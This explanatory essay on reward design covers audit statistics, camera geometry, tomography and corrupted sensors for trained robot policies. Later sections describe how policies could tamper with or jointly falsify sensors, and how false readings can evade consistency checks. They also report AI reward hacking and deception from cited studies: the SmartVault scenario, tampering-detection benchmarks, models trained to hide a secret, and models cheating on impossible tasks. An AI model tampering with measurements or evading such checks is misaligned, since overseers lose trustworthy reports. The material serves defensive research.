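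The order matters because the training method compares 16 attempts at each problem. A hack that is the only accepted attempt gets 15 times as much credit as one among 15 accepted attempts, so catching it has a larger effect. The low score matters too, because if a caught hack scores the same as an ordinary failure, a group whose only accepted attempts are hacks ends up with 16 equal scores, and the model learns nothing from that group. A lower score pushes the model away from the hack. Li and colleagues used the problems' real tests as audits and assume these are reliable.

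### How many audits find an error

Audits can also check a finished model. If a share ε of its accepted responses are wrong, n random audits miss every error with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To find at least one with 95 percent confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε).

For an error rate of 1 percent, the right side is 298.1, so the designer needs 299 audits. The number is roughly 3/ε:

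| Error rate | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If 299 random audits find no errors, the designer can rule out an error rate of 1 percent or more at 95 percent confidence. Estimating a rate near 1 percent to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 audits. If audits recognize only half of all errors, they find errors at half the true rate, so the designer must run 598 audits without finding an error, instead of 299, to rule out the same rate.

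The calculation requires a random sample of the model's current responses. Li and colleagues' targeted audits are useful for training, but the error rate they find is not the model's overall error rate. Further training can change the overall rate, so the designer needs a new sample afterward. The number of audits needed depends on how common an error is, not on how much harm it does. A behavior that wrecks a robot once in 10,000 episodes would take about 30,000 audits to find.

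### Assumptions instead of audits

When the data cannot separate two hypotheses, the odds between them depend entirely on what the designer assumed beforehand. One common assumption is that simpler hypotheses are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this assumption does not help to infer people's goals from their behavior. A person who pursues a goal competently behaves exactly like one who has the opposite goal and always acts against it. The second description is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the goal and the person's response to it. An even simpler description gives the person no goal and just lists what they do. The argument isn't fully formal, because simplicity depends on the language used, and someone could invent a language in which the true goal has the shortest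 description.

Preferring simpler assignments does little to help in the verifier's case either. The simplest assignment is c = R, under which the verifier makes no mistakes. The swapped assignment R − c₁ takes only one more subtraction to describe than c₁, so this preference barely separates the two.

An assumption needs support from outside the record, such as the definition of a prime number, the laws of motion or earlier cases where someone checked the truth. Such earlier cases support a depth estimator's prior if the network learned from images with measured distances. But those images support the prior only for similar scenes, and training may lead a policy to scenes where the prior is wrong.

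Everitt and colleagues assume that few states have corrupt rewards, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses. They show that an agent that picks the state with the highest observed reward can still lose almost 1 per step, the worst possible result, because that state may be one of the few corrupt ones. An agent that uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true rewards can do just as badly. An agent that chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is above a suitable threshold is safer. It loses at most about 0.06 per step on average if at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt. A designer could check that 0.1 percent limit by auditing about 3,000 randomly chosen states, but not by auditing only the states that a trained policy prefers.

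## How far do extra views remove the ambiguity?

A second camera in another place can often separate scenes that look identical to the first, which more data from the first camera cannot do. This works best when the designer knows exactly where both cameras are.

### Two cameras in known positions

The earlier camera, with a focal length of f = 500 pixels, recorded a ball 2 m away and 0.2 m to the side at x = 50, the same position as a gripper 1 m away and 0.1 m to the side. An identical camera B = 0.5 m farther to that side, facing the same way, records the ball at 500 × (0.2 − 0.5)/2 = −75 and the gripper at 500 × (0.1 − 0.5)/1 = −200. A gripper that stops a metre short of the ball therefore fails a test that compares positions in both images.

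The two images also give the depth. The positions fX/Z and f(X − B)/Z differ by the *disparity* d = fB/Z, so Z = fB/d. The ball's disparity is 50 + 75 = 125 pixels, so its depth is 250/125 = 2 m. The gripper's disparity is 250 pixels, so its depth is 1 m. This method is called *triangulation*. The point lies somewhere on a ray from each camera, and the two rays cross at one place.

Triangulation fails on the line that joins the two camera centers, because both rays run along that line. The line is out of view when the cameras are side by side, but straight ahead when one is behind the other. If the second camera is 0.5 m in front of the first, every point on the line appears at the center of both images. Points near the line are also hard to place. A point 2 m from the first camera and 1 cm off the line appears 2.5 pixels from the center of the first image and 3.3 pixels from the center of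 the second.

If all the camera centers lie on one line, the points on that line share their images, however many cameras there are. *A Classification of Critical Configurations for any Number of Projective Views* (Bråtelund, 2024) proves that this is the only case in which extra views fail to tell single points apart. Adding one camera off the line separates them.

The proof assumes that a point's position in every image is known. Software has to find that position by matching points between the images, and repeated patterns can lead to wrong matches. Vertical stripes 5 cm apart on a wall 2 m away appear 12.5 pixels apart in both images. Stripes about 4.5 cm apart on a wall 1.82 m away also appear 12.5 pixels apart. Their disparity is 137.5 pixels instead of 125, a difference of exactly one stripe spacing, so the two walls give the same pair of images except at the edges of the pattern.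 A second camera also gives no information about the inside of an opaque can.

### From an exact ambiguity to a tolerance

Differentiating Z = fB/d gives a slope of −fB/d², which equals −Z²/(fB). An error of one pixel in disparity therefore changes the estimated depth by about

Z²/(fB).

At 2 m this is 4/250 m, or 1.6 cm. At 4 m it is 6.4 cm. If the cameras were 5 cm apart, it would be 16 cm at 2 m.

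Suppose the software rounds disparity to the nearest pixel. All depths from about 1.992 m to 2.008 m then give the same reading, so the gripper can earn a reward for equal disparity while 1.5 cm short of the ball. An error that size would be harmless when parking a cart, but it prevents the gripper from holding the ball. If closing the last gap takes effort or risks knocking the ball away, training can favor stopping short, just as a small energy penalty favored fakes over real grasps. Finer matching narrows this range of depths but doesn't reduce it to zero.

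### Cameras in unknown positions

Sometimes the designer has the images but not the camera positions, and must work out the cameras and the scene together. Write each point X as four numbers (its three coordinates and a 1) and each camera as a 3 × 4 matrix P, so that PX gives the image position up to scale. For any invertible 4 × 4 matrix H,

(PH⁻¹)(HX) = PX.

Replacing every camera P with PH⁻¹ and every point X with HX therefore changes no image, however many cameras there are. Mapping X to HX is a *projective transformation*. It keeps straight lines straight and never merges two points, but it can change lengths, angles and proportions. The images may show whether a peg's tip has reached a mark, but not how many centimetres away it is if it stopped short. If the designer knows the cameras' focal lengths and other internal settings, enough images usually determine the scene up to its position,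 orientation and scale.

In a *degenerate configuration*, which geometers call critical, the images do not determine the arrangement of cameras and points even up to a projective transformation. Another arrangement that is not projectively equivalent gives the same images.

For two cameras, a short calculation shows where such points must lie. Every pair of cameras has a 3 × 3 matrix F such that the two image positions x and y of any point satisfy xᵀFy = 0, which expresses that the two rays meet. Let P₁ and P₂ be the true cameras, and let F′ be the matrix of a false pair that gives the same images. Every true point X must then satisfy

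(P₁X)ᵀF′(P₂X) = 0.

X appears twice, so the equation is quadratic and its solutions form a quadric surface, such as a cone or a hyperboloid shaped like a cooling tower. Both camera centers lie on the surface, because P₁X is zero at one and P₂X is zero at the other. *Critical configurations for two projective views, a new approach* (Bråtelund, 2021) works out exactly which of these surfaces are degenerate. A degenerate surface must consist of straight lines, but Magri (2026) notes that this condition is not sufficient.

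A pair of planes also counts as a quadric, which makes one degenerate case common. If all the matched points lie on a flat tabletop, the quadric can be the tabletop plus any plane through both camera centers. Two images from cameras with unknown settings then do not determine the cameras' relative placement, which the designer needs to triangulate anything above the table.

With more cameras, each pair adds a quadric, and the points must lie on all of them, which usually confines them to a curve. According to *Critical configurations for three projective views* (Bråtelund, 2023), three cameras with unknown settings and six or fewer points are always degenerate, while eight or more points are degenerate only in special positions. *Critical Curves and Surfaces for Euclidean Reconstruction* (Kahl and Hartley) shows that even when the settings are known, for any placement of three cameras, some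 curve of degree four can hold any number of points that the images do not determine.

Some configurations also stay degenerate with any number of cameras. *A Critical Configuration for Reconstruction from Rectilinear Motion*, by Hartley and Kahl, describes one in which the cameras lie on a straight line and the points lie on a twisted cubic, a curve such as (t, t², t³). Bråtelund's 2024 classification corrects a later list by Hartley and Kahl, which included some configurations that are not degenerate, but it confirms that most degenerate three-camera configurations stay degenerate as more cameras are added.

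### Rare by chance, but perhaps not under optimization

The equation of a quadric has ten coefficients, but only nine free numbers, since multiplying the equation by a constant doesn't change the quadric. Two camera centers and seven points impose nine conditions, so some quadric always passes through all of them, but an eighth point placed at random almost certainly misses it. Bråtelund expects that when there is plenty of data, noise alone will keep real configurations from being exactly degenerate, though he cites earlier findings that reconstruction becomes less stable near degenerate ones.

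A policy in training does not place objects at random, so one that can move objects or a camera could learn to approach a degenerate configuration if the resulting errors raised its reward. This is an inference from the geometry, and none of these papers tested it. The policy would not have to reach such a configuration exactly, because a false arrangement only has to match the images to within the pixel error. Fixing the cameras in place and measuring their positions beforehand removes this opportunity, except for points on a line that passes through all the camera centers.

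### Looking through the object

A radiograph records the total density along each line through an object, so it can show an interior that ordinary cameras miss. But different interiors can have the same totals. These two grids have a sum of 1 in every row and every column:

| Grid 1 | | Grid 2 | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A radiograph along the diagonal separates them, since the main diagonal adds up to 2 in one grid and 0 in the other. However, a third direction does not separate all larger grids. If we shift a copy of any finite pattern of numbers along the direction of the beam and subtract it from the original, the total along each beam is zero, because the beam crosses the same numbers in the pattern and in the copy.

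Starting from a single 1, a shift to the right gives 1, −1. A downward shift of that gives the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which is the difference between the two grids above. A diagonal shift of the result gives

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |

Every row, column and diagonal parallel to the main one now sums to zero. Each further direction takes one more step, and some entry at the edge always stays nonzero. Adding the final pattern to a solid block of density 2 gives a block with dense and light spots, but its radiographs in all the chosen directions match those of the uniform block.

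Smith, Solmon and Wagner proved a stronger result in *Practical and mathematical aspects of the problem of reconstructing objects from radiographs* (1977). For any smooth density and any finite set of directions, other densities with the same outer shape give the same radiographs, and their interiors can differ almost arbitrarily from the original. So even a reward computed from a hundred radiographs of a weld is the same for some welds with different interiors. A robot may not be able to produce such a weld, though, because the pattern above can have up to 2ⁿ nonzero entries for n directions.

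### What a restriction adds

Far fewer radiographs are enough if the designer already knows, for example, that the object has uniform density and is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Gardner and McMullen (1980), in *On Hammer's X-Ray Problem*, proved that radiographs in four suitable directions distinguish such an object from every other object of this kind.

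The choice of directions matters more than their number. Gardner states in *Geometric Tomography* that, for flat shapes, a finite set of directions removes the ambiguity if and only if they are not all edge directions of a single regular polygon or a stretched or sheared copy of one. Three directions are never enough, because some triangle has edges in those directions, and every triangle is a stretched or sheared equilateral triangle.

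Four directions spaced 45 degrees apart also fail, because they are the edge directions of a regular octagon. They do not distinguish a square from the same square turned by 45 degrees. Reflecting a shape in a line perpendicular to the beam leaves the length of material along each beam unchanged, and for these four directions the reflection turns one square into the other. In the same way, 180 radiographs one degree apart do not distinguish a regular 180-sided polygon from the same polygon turned by one degree. This ambiguity hardly matters, because the outlines differ by at most about 0.15 mm for polygons with a radius of 1 m.

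Gardner explains that four directions always work if the cross ratio of their slopes, a certain ratio of differences between the slopes, is transcendental. Horizontal, vertical, slope 1 and slope π meet this condition. For convex sets of points on a flat grid, *Discrete tomography* shows that any seven different directions along the grid are enough.

Assuming that a part is convex and uniformly dense rules out alternatives that no finite number of radiographs could. But the radiographs cannot confirm these assumptions, since a uniform convex part and the same part with a hidden pattern of dense and light spots can have the same four radiographs. If a robot earns reward for castings without cavities, assuming that the castings are convex already assumes that they have no cavities, which is what the reward was meant to check.

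Restricting the shape also helps when ordinary cameras are in unknown positions. In *Projective Variety Recovery from Unknown Linear Projections*, Kaminski (2026) considers smooth shapes defined by as few polynomial equations as their dimension allows. If such a shape has degree above two, a pair of images from typical positions leaves only finitely many possible camera arrangements, up to a projective transformation.

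### Training with four viewpoints

Even where several views could geometrically separate two behaviors, a reward benefits only if its score uses the difference. In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a multi-view reward on nine simulated humanoid tasks and ten robot-arm tasks. Each task already had a numerical reward, for example for running at a target speed, and their method added visual feedback.

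During training, the researchers rendered one episode in nine as a video from a viewpoint chosen at random from four spaced 90 degrees apart. A pretrained model scored how well the video matched a phrase such as "a humanoid robot running". Front views often scored higher than other views of the same behavior, so the researchers did not use these scores directly. They trained a network on the robot's states to reproduce the model's comparisons between videos, including videos from different viewpoints. A second training term made the network represent motions similarly when their videos were similar. The visual reward compared the robot's current state with states from the ten best-scoring sequences so far, and faded as the robot's behavior came to resemble them.

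The table compares training with one fixed viewpoint and with all four. Scores can reach 1,000.

| Task | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Random choice of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 914 | 929 | 912 | 931 | 919 |
| Run | 611 | 651 | 875 | 568 | 749 |
| Walk on slopes | 560 | 639 | 647 | 658 | 735 |
| Sit on a movable chair | 528 | 659 | 452 | 724 | 757 |

Luo, Zhang and colleagues report that going from one view to four added 98 points for running, 96 for slopes and 98 for sitting, which equals the differences between the four-view scores and those from the 90° camera. Four views scored 77 points higher than the best single camera on slopes and 33 higher in sitting, but 126 lower in running. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the averages come from three runs, and most single-camera results for these tasks had a standard deviation above 100 points. The clearer advantage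 is that the designer does not have to guess the right camera, since a wrong guess for sitting could mean a score of 452 instead of 724.

Another version rendered all four videos of the same episode and gave them to the scoring model together. The scores were lower on all four tasks, at 879, 673, 596 and 511. The researchers suggest that joining the videos disrupted the continuity of fast motion. Whatever the cause, the loss arose in the scoring, because the four videos together contain everything that any single view does and more.

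The visual feedback corrected some faults in the numerical reward. In the sitting task, the numerical reward was high whenever the robot was close to the chair, even if it sat on a chair leg or leaned on the seat. The visual feedback lowered the reward for these poses. But training on the visual reward alone failed, with scores below 10 on all four tasks. In a further task, a humanoid walks through a dense field of poles that often hide parts of its body. The combined reward raised the score on this task from 602 to 956. The score of 602 was obtained without visual feedback, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having several views.

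### Averaging scores from separate views

A simpler design scores each view separately and averages the results. *RMTL* (2026) does this with six cameras around a robot arm, and shows a moment when the six scores differ substantially. The average is steadier over time than any one score, but it can hide a failure that only one view reveals. If five cameras show an apparent grasp and score 1 while the sixth shows a gap and scores 0, the average is 0.83. A real grasp averages only 0.67 if four cameras see it clearly and score 1 while the other two score 0. Taking the lowest score would reject the fake grasp but also the real one.

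Averaging can still make a reward model slightly more accurate on ordinary recordings. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) tested reward models on three real tasks, using a fixed camera and a wrist camera. A measure of how well one model ranked frames by progress, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.849 with the better camera alone to 0.869 with the average of both. The recordings were demonstrations, not attempts by a policy trained to raise the score.

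### Whether models combine the views

A judge that receives several images together has to work out how they relate. Feng, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Seeing Across Views* with 1,708 multiple-choice questions about robot scenes recorded by several cameras. People answered 91.0 percent correctly and GPT-5 answered 56.4 percent. Random guessing gave 19.7 percent, and many other models scored close to that. On questions about matching an object in one view to an object in another, GPT-5 scored 29 percent and people scored 95 percent.

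GPT-5's accuracy on distance questions fell by about 19 percent when it received only one view, so it did make some use of the additional images. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones have overtaken them, so a designer would have to repeat the test on a current judge.

Feng and colleagues also gave three of the models an extra view that another network had generated from the existing images. Accuracy fell for all three, by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. A generated view is computed from images the model already has, so it cannot help tell apart scenes that produce the same images. Estimated depth maps have the same limitation, but they raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 3 points, presumably because they made information in the images easier to use.

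*Recovering the View* (2026) tested two-armed robots that could move a camera when something blocked their view, and found that restoring the view did not by itself guarantee that the robots would succeed at the task.

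## What if some of the sensors can be corrupted?

When a camera image shows a ball in a robot's fingers, the fingers may really hold the ball, or the robot may have moved a photograph of a held ball in front of the lens. The two states belong to the same indistinguishable class, so they earn the same reward. Sensor tampering is therefore another way for different states to produce the same reading, as they can when the view is blocked or when the image loses depth.

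Tampering can make an extra sensor less useful. A second camera can distinguish behaviors that give the same readings on the first only if the robot has not put a photograph in front of the second lens too. If a policy can make every sensor give any reading, each bad state has a version with the same readings as a good one, and no reward computed from those readings can tell them apart. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore has to assume a limit, s, on how many sensors can be wrong.

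### How many sensors must differ

Suppose at most s sensors can be corrupted to give any reading, and nobody knows which ones. Let D be the number of sensors whose uncorrupted readings differ between two states of the scene, z and z′.

If D is at most 2s, states z and z′ can produce the same record. We can split the sensors whose uncorrupted readings differ between the two states into two groups of at most s each. In one possible record, the first group gives its uncorrupted readings for z and the second gives its uncorrupted readings for z′. Corrupting the second group in state z can produce this record, and so can corrupting the first group in state z′.

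If D is at least 2s + 1, no record fits both states. Any record that z can produce differs from the honest record of z on at most s sensors, and the same holds for z′. If a record fitted both, the two honest records would differ on at most 2s sensors. A designer can therefore always tell two states apart exactly when their honest records differ on at least 2s + 1 sensors.

Detecting that something is wrong requires a difference D of only s + 1, because corrupting s sensors in state z can reproduce the honest record of z′ only if D is at most s. That difference is enough if the reward is given only for records that a good state would produce with every sensor intact, because tampering in a bad state then never earns it. But a robot that does good work can also lose this reward when a sensor breaks. Giving the correct reward despite s faults requires a difference of 2s + 1.

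### Three sensors on one drawer

Suppose a camera, a laser rangefinder and a counter on the rail all measure how far a drawer is open. Any two distances give different readings on all three sensors, so D = 3. The table shows what a designer can conclude from two records, with readings in centimetres.

| Sensors that may be corrupt | Record 40, 40, 40 | Record 40, 40, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | Open 40 cm | Open 40 cm |
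| At most 2 | Open 40 cm | Open 40 cm or closed |
| All 3 | Nothing | Nothing |

If one of the three sensors is corrupted, the majority reading is still correct. If two are corrupted, the majority may be wrong, but three readings of "open" still prove that the drawer is open, because at least one of them comes from an uncorrupted sensor.

Real sensors also have small errors, so uncorrupted readings rarely match exactly. If the drawer is closed, the two uncorrupted readings might be 0 and 0.4 cm while the corrupt one is 90 cm. The average is about 30 cm, but the median is 0.4 cm. If at most one of three readings is corrupt, the median always lies within the range of the uncorrupted ones, whereas a single corrupt reading can move the average by any amount.

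### Only differences in value matter

The rule only has to hold for pairs of states that differ on at most 2s sensors, because only those pairs could have produced the same record. If the two states in each such pair have the same true value, the designer can set the reward to that value without knowing which state is the real one. If their values differ by at most δ, midpoint scoring limits the loss to δ, as before.

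For example, if only the camera shows what is inside the drawer, tampering with the camera can hide the contents. This does no harm if the designer cares only about how far the drawer is open.

### Corruption over time

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) derives a version of the rule for linear systems. An attacker controls a fixed set of at most s sensors and can add any numbers to their readings. Two starting states differ on a sensor if its uncorrupted readings for them ever differ. The designer can recover the starting state if and only if every pair of starting states differs on more than 2s sensors. Fawzi and colleagues note that, with one reading per sensor, this is the condition for a code to correct s errors. With p sensors, recovery requires s to be less than p/2, and almost all systems allow recovery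 for any such s.

A system is observable if uncorrupted sensor readings determine its starting state, and *k-sparse observable* if it stays observable after losing any k sensors. In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) prove that a designer can recover the state despite s corrupt sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

For the proof, suppose two starting states x and x′ are both consistent with a record, each with its own set of at most s corrupted sensors. Together, the two sets contain at most 2s sensors. The remaining sensors are uncorrupted in both cases, so x and x′ give them the same readings at every step. If the system is still observable from these sensors alone, x and x′ must be equal.

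Conversely, suppose the system stops being observable when some set of 2s sensors is removed. Then there is a nonzero difference d that never affects the remaining readings, so the uncorrupted records of states x and x + d differ only on the removed sensors. As in the counting argument, an attacker can split those sensors into two halves, corrupting one half when the state is x and the other when it is x + d, to produce the same record in both cases.

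Suppose the cart from the earlier examples has two position sensors and a speedometer, and at most one of the three is corrupt. Removing both position sensors leaves only the speedometer, which cannot determine the position, so the system is not 2-sparse observable. If the cart is stationary and one position sensor reads 0 m from the dock while the other reads 10 m, either could be wrong. Two carts with different velocities, however, produce different readings on all three sensors over time, because two successive positions determine the velocity. In a single reading, if the carts were at the same position, only the speedometer would differ. A reward for stopping therefore still works with one corrupt sensor, but a reward for stopping at the dock does not.

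These results assume that the designer knows the inputs, which are the policy's actions. If nobody records them, the same argument works with strong observability in place of ordinary observability. Finding the largest tolerable s can take a lot of computation. The direct method that Fawzi and colleagues describe may have to check 2ᵖ sets of sensors, or about a million for 20 sensors.

The proofs also assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic when taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. But a robot arm can block one camera now and another a second later, so s has to include every sensor that the arm might disturb during the episode.

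### False readings that agree with each other

Many monitoring systems look for corrupt sensors by checking whether the readings are consistent with one another. Operators of a power grid, for example, estimate n unknown quantities x from m meter readings y. In a simplified linear model, y equals Hx plus small errors, where H is a known matrix. They compute the best-fitting estimate x̂ and suspect bad readings if the misfit ‖y − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold.

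Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows H can defeat this check. The attacker picks any error c and adds Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new misfit is

‖(y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖y − Hx̂‖.

The misfit is unchanged, so the false readings pass the check if the original ones did. The false readings are identical to those that a real change of c in the state would produce.

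Suppose two tanks hold 3 and 4 tonnes of water, and three meters weigh the first tank, the second tank and both together. The correct readings are 3, 4 and 7. Changing only the first reading to 5 gives 5, 4 and 7, which do not add up. Changing the third reading as well gives 5, 4 and 9, which are the correct readings for tanks holding 5 and 4 tonnes. The real state and the false one differ on two meters, so a consistency check catches one corrupted meter but can miss two, in line with the s + 1 rule.

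To imitate the change c, an attacker must corrupt as many meters as Hc has nonzero entries. Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated attacks on standard test grids. In the largest, which had 1,122 meters, corrupting 10 was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity. An attacker who aimed at the weakest point and accepted any error needed only 4. By the counting rules, no method can be guaranteed to detect 4 corrupt meters in that grid, or to correct for 2, even though more than 1,100 others are uncorrupted.

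An attacker has to find out H, which Liu, Ning and Reiter describe as difficult but possible. A policy in training would not need to know H in advance. If it tried a set of false readings that passed the check and raised its reward, training would reinforce producing them.

### Protecting some of the readings

The attack fails if enough meters are protected from the attacker. Let H_P contain the rows of H for the protected meters. The attacker cannot change their readings, so the error c must satisfy H_P c = 0. If H_P has rank n, the only solution is c = 0, and anything false the attacker adds to the other readings disturbs the fit.

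Ruling out an attack requires protecting at least n of the m meters, where n is the number of unknown quantities. Protecting fewer leaves at least m − n + 1 meters exposed, and Liu, Ning and Reiter prove that an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always construct an attack. In the example with the tanks, n = 2, and protecting any two of the three meters works. The largest test grid has about 300 unknown quantities, so its operators would have to protect more than a quarter of the meters.

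A designer may need to protect fewer meters if the true value depends on only part of the state. Suppose the true value is a weighted sum w·x. The protected meters then have to rule out only the errors that change this sum, and they do so if w is a linear combination of their rows. A designer who cares only about the total amount of water has to protect just the third meter. If several sets of meters would work, the designer can choose between them by cost.

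A sensor used to compute a reward is protected if the policy can change its reading only by changing the quantity it measures. A locked door may keep outside attackers away from a meter without stopping the policy from corrupting its reading.

### When one action reaches every sensor

A small s is plausible for a burglar who has time to disable two alarms but not five. It is harder to justify for an optimizer, because one action may corrupt many sensors at once. If the three drawer sensors write to the same log file, a program that edits the file corrupts all three, while a robot that covers a lens corrupts only one. The designer should therefore group sensors that a single action can falsify, for instance because they share a computer, a power supply or a line of sight. If the groups do not overlap, the counting rules apply to groups instead of sensors. For a program that can edit the log,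 the three drawer sensors form one group, and even s = 1 rules out any guarantee.

Failure rates from ordinary use do not justify a small s either. If each of three sensors falsely reports success 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three do so together once in a million readings. But that rate covers only accidental failures. Training can make the joint failure common, because a policy that earns reward when all three sensors report success gets more reward from any action that makes them fail together.

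Penalizing effort can deter tampering if tampering takes more effort than the real task. Suppose a reward requires every sensor to report an open drawer. The robot incurs an energy penalty of 0.3 for opening the drawer and 0.1 for each sensor it falsifies. With one sensor, it earns more reward by tampering, but with five, the penalty for tampering rises to 0.5 and opening the drawer earns more. If the robot can instead edit the log that all the sensors write to, for a penalty of 0.2, tampering earns more reward no matter how many sensors there are.

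Another approach, which *some hacky elk ideas* discusses, is to hold back some of the data as a check. If the reward never depends on a certain sensor, training does not directly reward falsifying its readings. This helps when falsifying them takes separate work, but a convincing replica of an object would look real on a held-back camera as well as on the others. And if the designer discards each policy that fails the check and trains again until one passes, the process also selects for policies whose readings on the held-back sensor pass the check.

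### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which an AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and it carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan that stops a thief could lead to the same video as one that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera.

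The owner could install more sensors, including cameras that watch one another. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because it may stop working once the AI can make sophisticated enough plans, and they want a method that works even in the worst case. They also consider it dangerous and unstable to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI itself. Sending someone to look inside has the same problem, because an inspector is another sensor. In the worst case, the AI could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

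The first reason is, in effect, that no limit s is safe to assume for every possible planner. A particular AI might still be unable to corrupt every sensor in a real vault, and protected readings would still give a guarantee. But the designer would have to establish that those readings are out of the AI's reach, without being able to follow its plans.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu propose using the AI's own prediction model instead. If the model correctly predicts that the video will show a diamond after a thief has taken it, its calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. They would train an additional part of the network, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would supply the correct answers for simple scenes they fully understand.

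Two different reporters fit those answers equally well. One translates the prediction model's internal information about the vault, and the other predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They disagree only when people are wrong, and nobody can supply reliable answers for those cases. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the second reporter fits better because it reproduces them. The model's internal activity gives the designer an extra reading, but the training answers do not determine how to interpret it.

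### Detecting tampering from a model's internal activity

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets that model this problem. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome and a hidden label for whether the outcome occurred. In a trusted part of the data, the measurements always match the truth. The rest includes fake positives, in which every measurement indicates success but the outcome did not occur.

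| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python program leaves a "Diamond" object in a list | Greatest shine, greatest hardness, printed contents | The code removes the diamond, adds a hard rock and alters the other two checks |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches a profit target | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | The AI forges the website and the records |
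| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text shows each of three properties | Other edits add the same properties |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Five to ten tests | A wrong program passes every test |

In the vault programs, some single actions can affect all three measurements, such as replacing the whole vault with a fake one.

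The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements. In their most successful method, they then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recognize examples whose measurements disagreed. Tampering that reaches only some of the measurements often makes them disagree, and the researchers hoped that the internal signs of failed tampering would also appear when tampering succeeded. In a second method, they trained a classifier to separate trusted successes from other apparent successes, guessing that fake ones would look more unusual. In a third, they retrained the model's overall prediction of success without the untrusted examples in which all measurements were positive.

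Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a real success above a fake one, so chance is again 0.5. On the vault programs, the three methods scored 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89, close to a classifier trained on the true labels. On the stories, the first method was best but far from perfect. It also beat the simple baselines on text properties, though true labels would have allowed a larger improvement. On function correctness, no method significantly beat the baselines.

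The difference fits the reasoning behind the first method. In the vault programs and the stories, measurements rarely disagree unless something has interfered with them. But an ordinary wrong program often passes some tests and fails others, so disagreement in the function dataset is not evidence of tampering. That dataset was also hard because the model could not predict the test results well.

Roger and colleagues used examples from fixed datasets and did not train any policy to evade detection. They point out that a trained policy has an incentive to avoid leaving evidence, so there could be few failed attempts to learn from. They suggest having people create such attempts, or training a copy of the model in a safer setting to produce them.

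Roger and colleagues also argue that detection would be useful for many tasks because designers can build measurements that are reliable as long as nobody tampers with them. A commenter on the online post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objects that such measurements are impossible to build for most of the important tasks people want advanced AI to do. Roger and colleagues partly agree, since they expect detection to help little where people can't tell good intermediate work from bad, as may happen in research. If measurements can't separate good work from bad even without tampering, detecting tampering won't make them able to.

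Later experiments tested whether researchers can extract information that a model does not state. The models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* gave systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, yet simple classifiers on their internal activity could usually recover the right ones. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and recovered the word both from its outputs and from its internal activity. In a second paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), they trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. In the most effective methods, the researchers wrote the beginning of a reply and let the model continue, which often revealed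 the secret. In all three papers, the researchers had planted the behavior and could check the answers, but the designer of a system with a tampered sensor may have no correct answer to compare with.

A task that is impossible by design avoids this difficulty, because every reported success must be false. NIST, the US standards agency, describes impossible versions of common benchmarks that researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built to measure cheating. Some leading language models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These rates don't show how often the same models would cheat when they could succeed honestly.

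## How can a set of sensors be checked and chosen for a task?

The sensors for a reward must distinguish every pair of reachable states whose true values differ by more than δ, the largest loss the designer will accept, but they don't have to identify every state. If they do distinguish these pairs, midpoint scoring limits the loss to δ.

The sensors only need to distinguish between states that the policy can reach. In the earlier table of hand positions, a camera and a touch sensor together could not distinguish a real grasp (A) from a hover with the fingertips pressed on the tabletop (C). If a mechanical stop keeps the fingers off the tabletop, C and F cannot occur, and the touch sensor alone is enough.

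### Choosing sensors as a covering problem

Suppose states A and B are good, with a true value of 1, and C and D are bad, with a true value of 0. Sensor 1 responds only to A, sensor 2 only to D, and sensor 3 only to B. With a tolerance of 0.5, the sensors have to separate four pairs:

| Pair | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | separates | | |
| A and D | separates | separates | |
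| B and C | | | separates |
| B and D | | separates | separates |

A set of sensors is sufficient if it separates the pair in every row. Sensors 1 and 3 do this, and the designer can reward a response from either one. Neither responds to C or D, so those states stay merged. This is harmless because both are worth 0. Sensors 1 and 2 would leave B merged with C, and sensors 2 and 3 would leave A merged with C.

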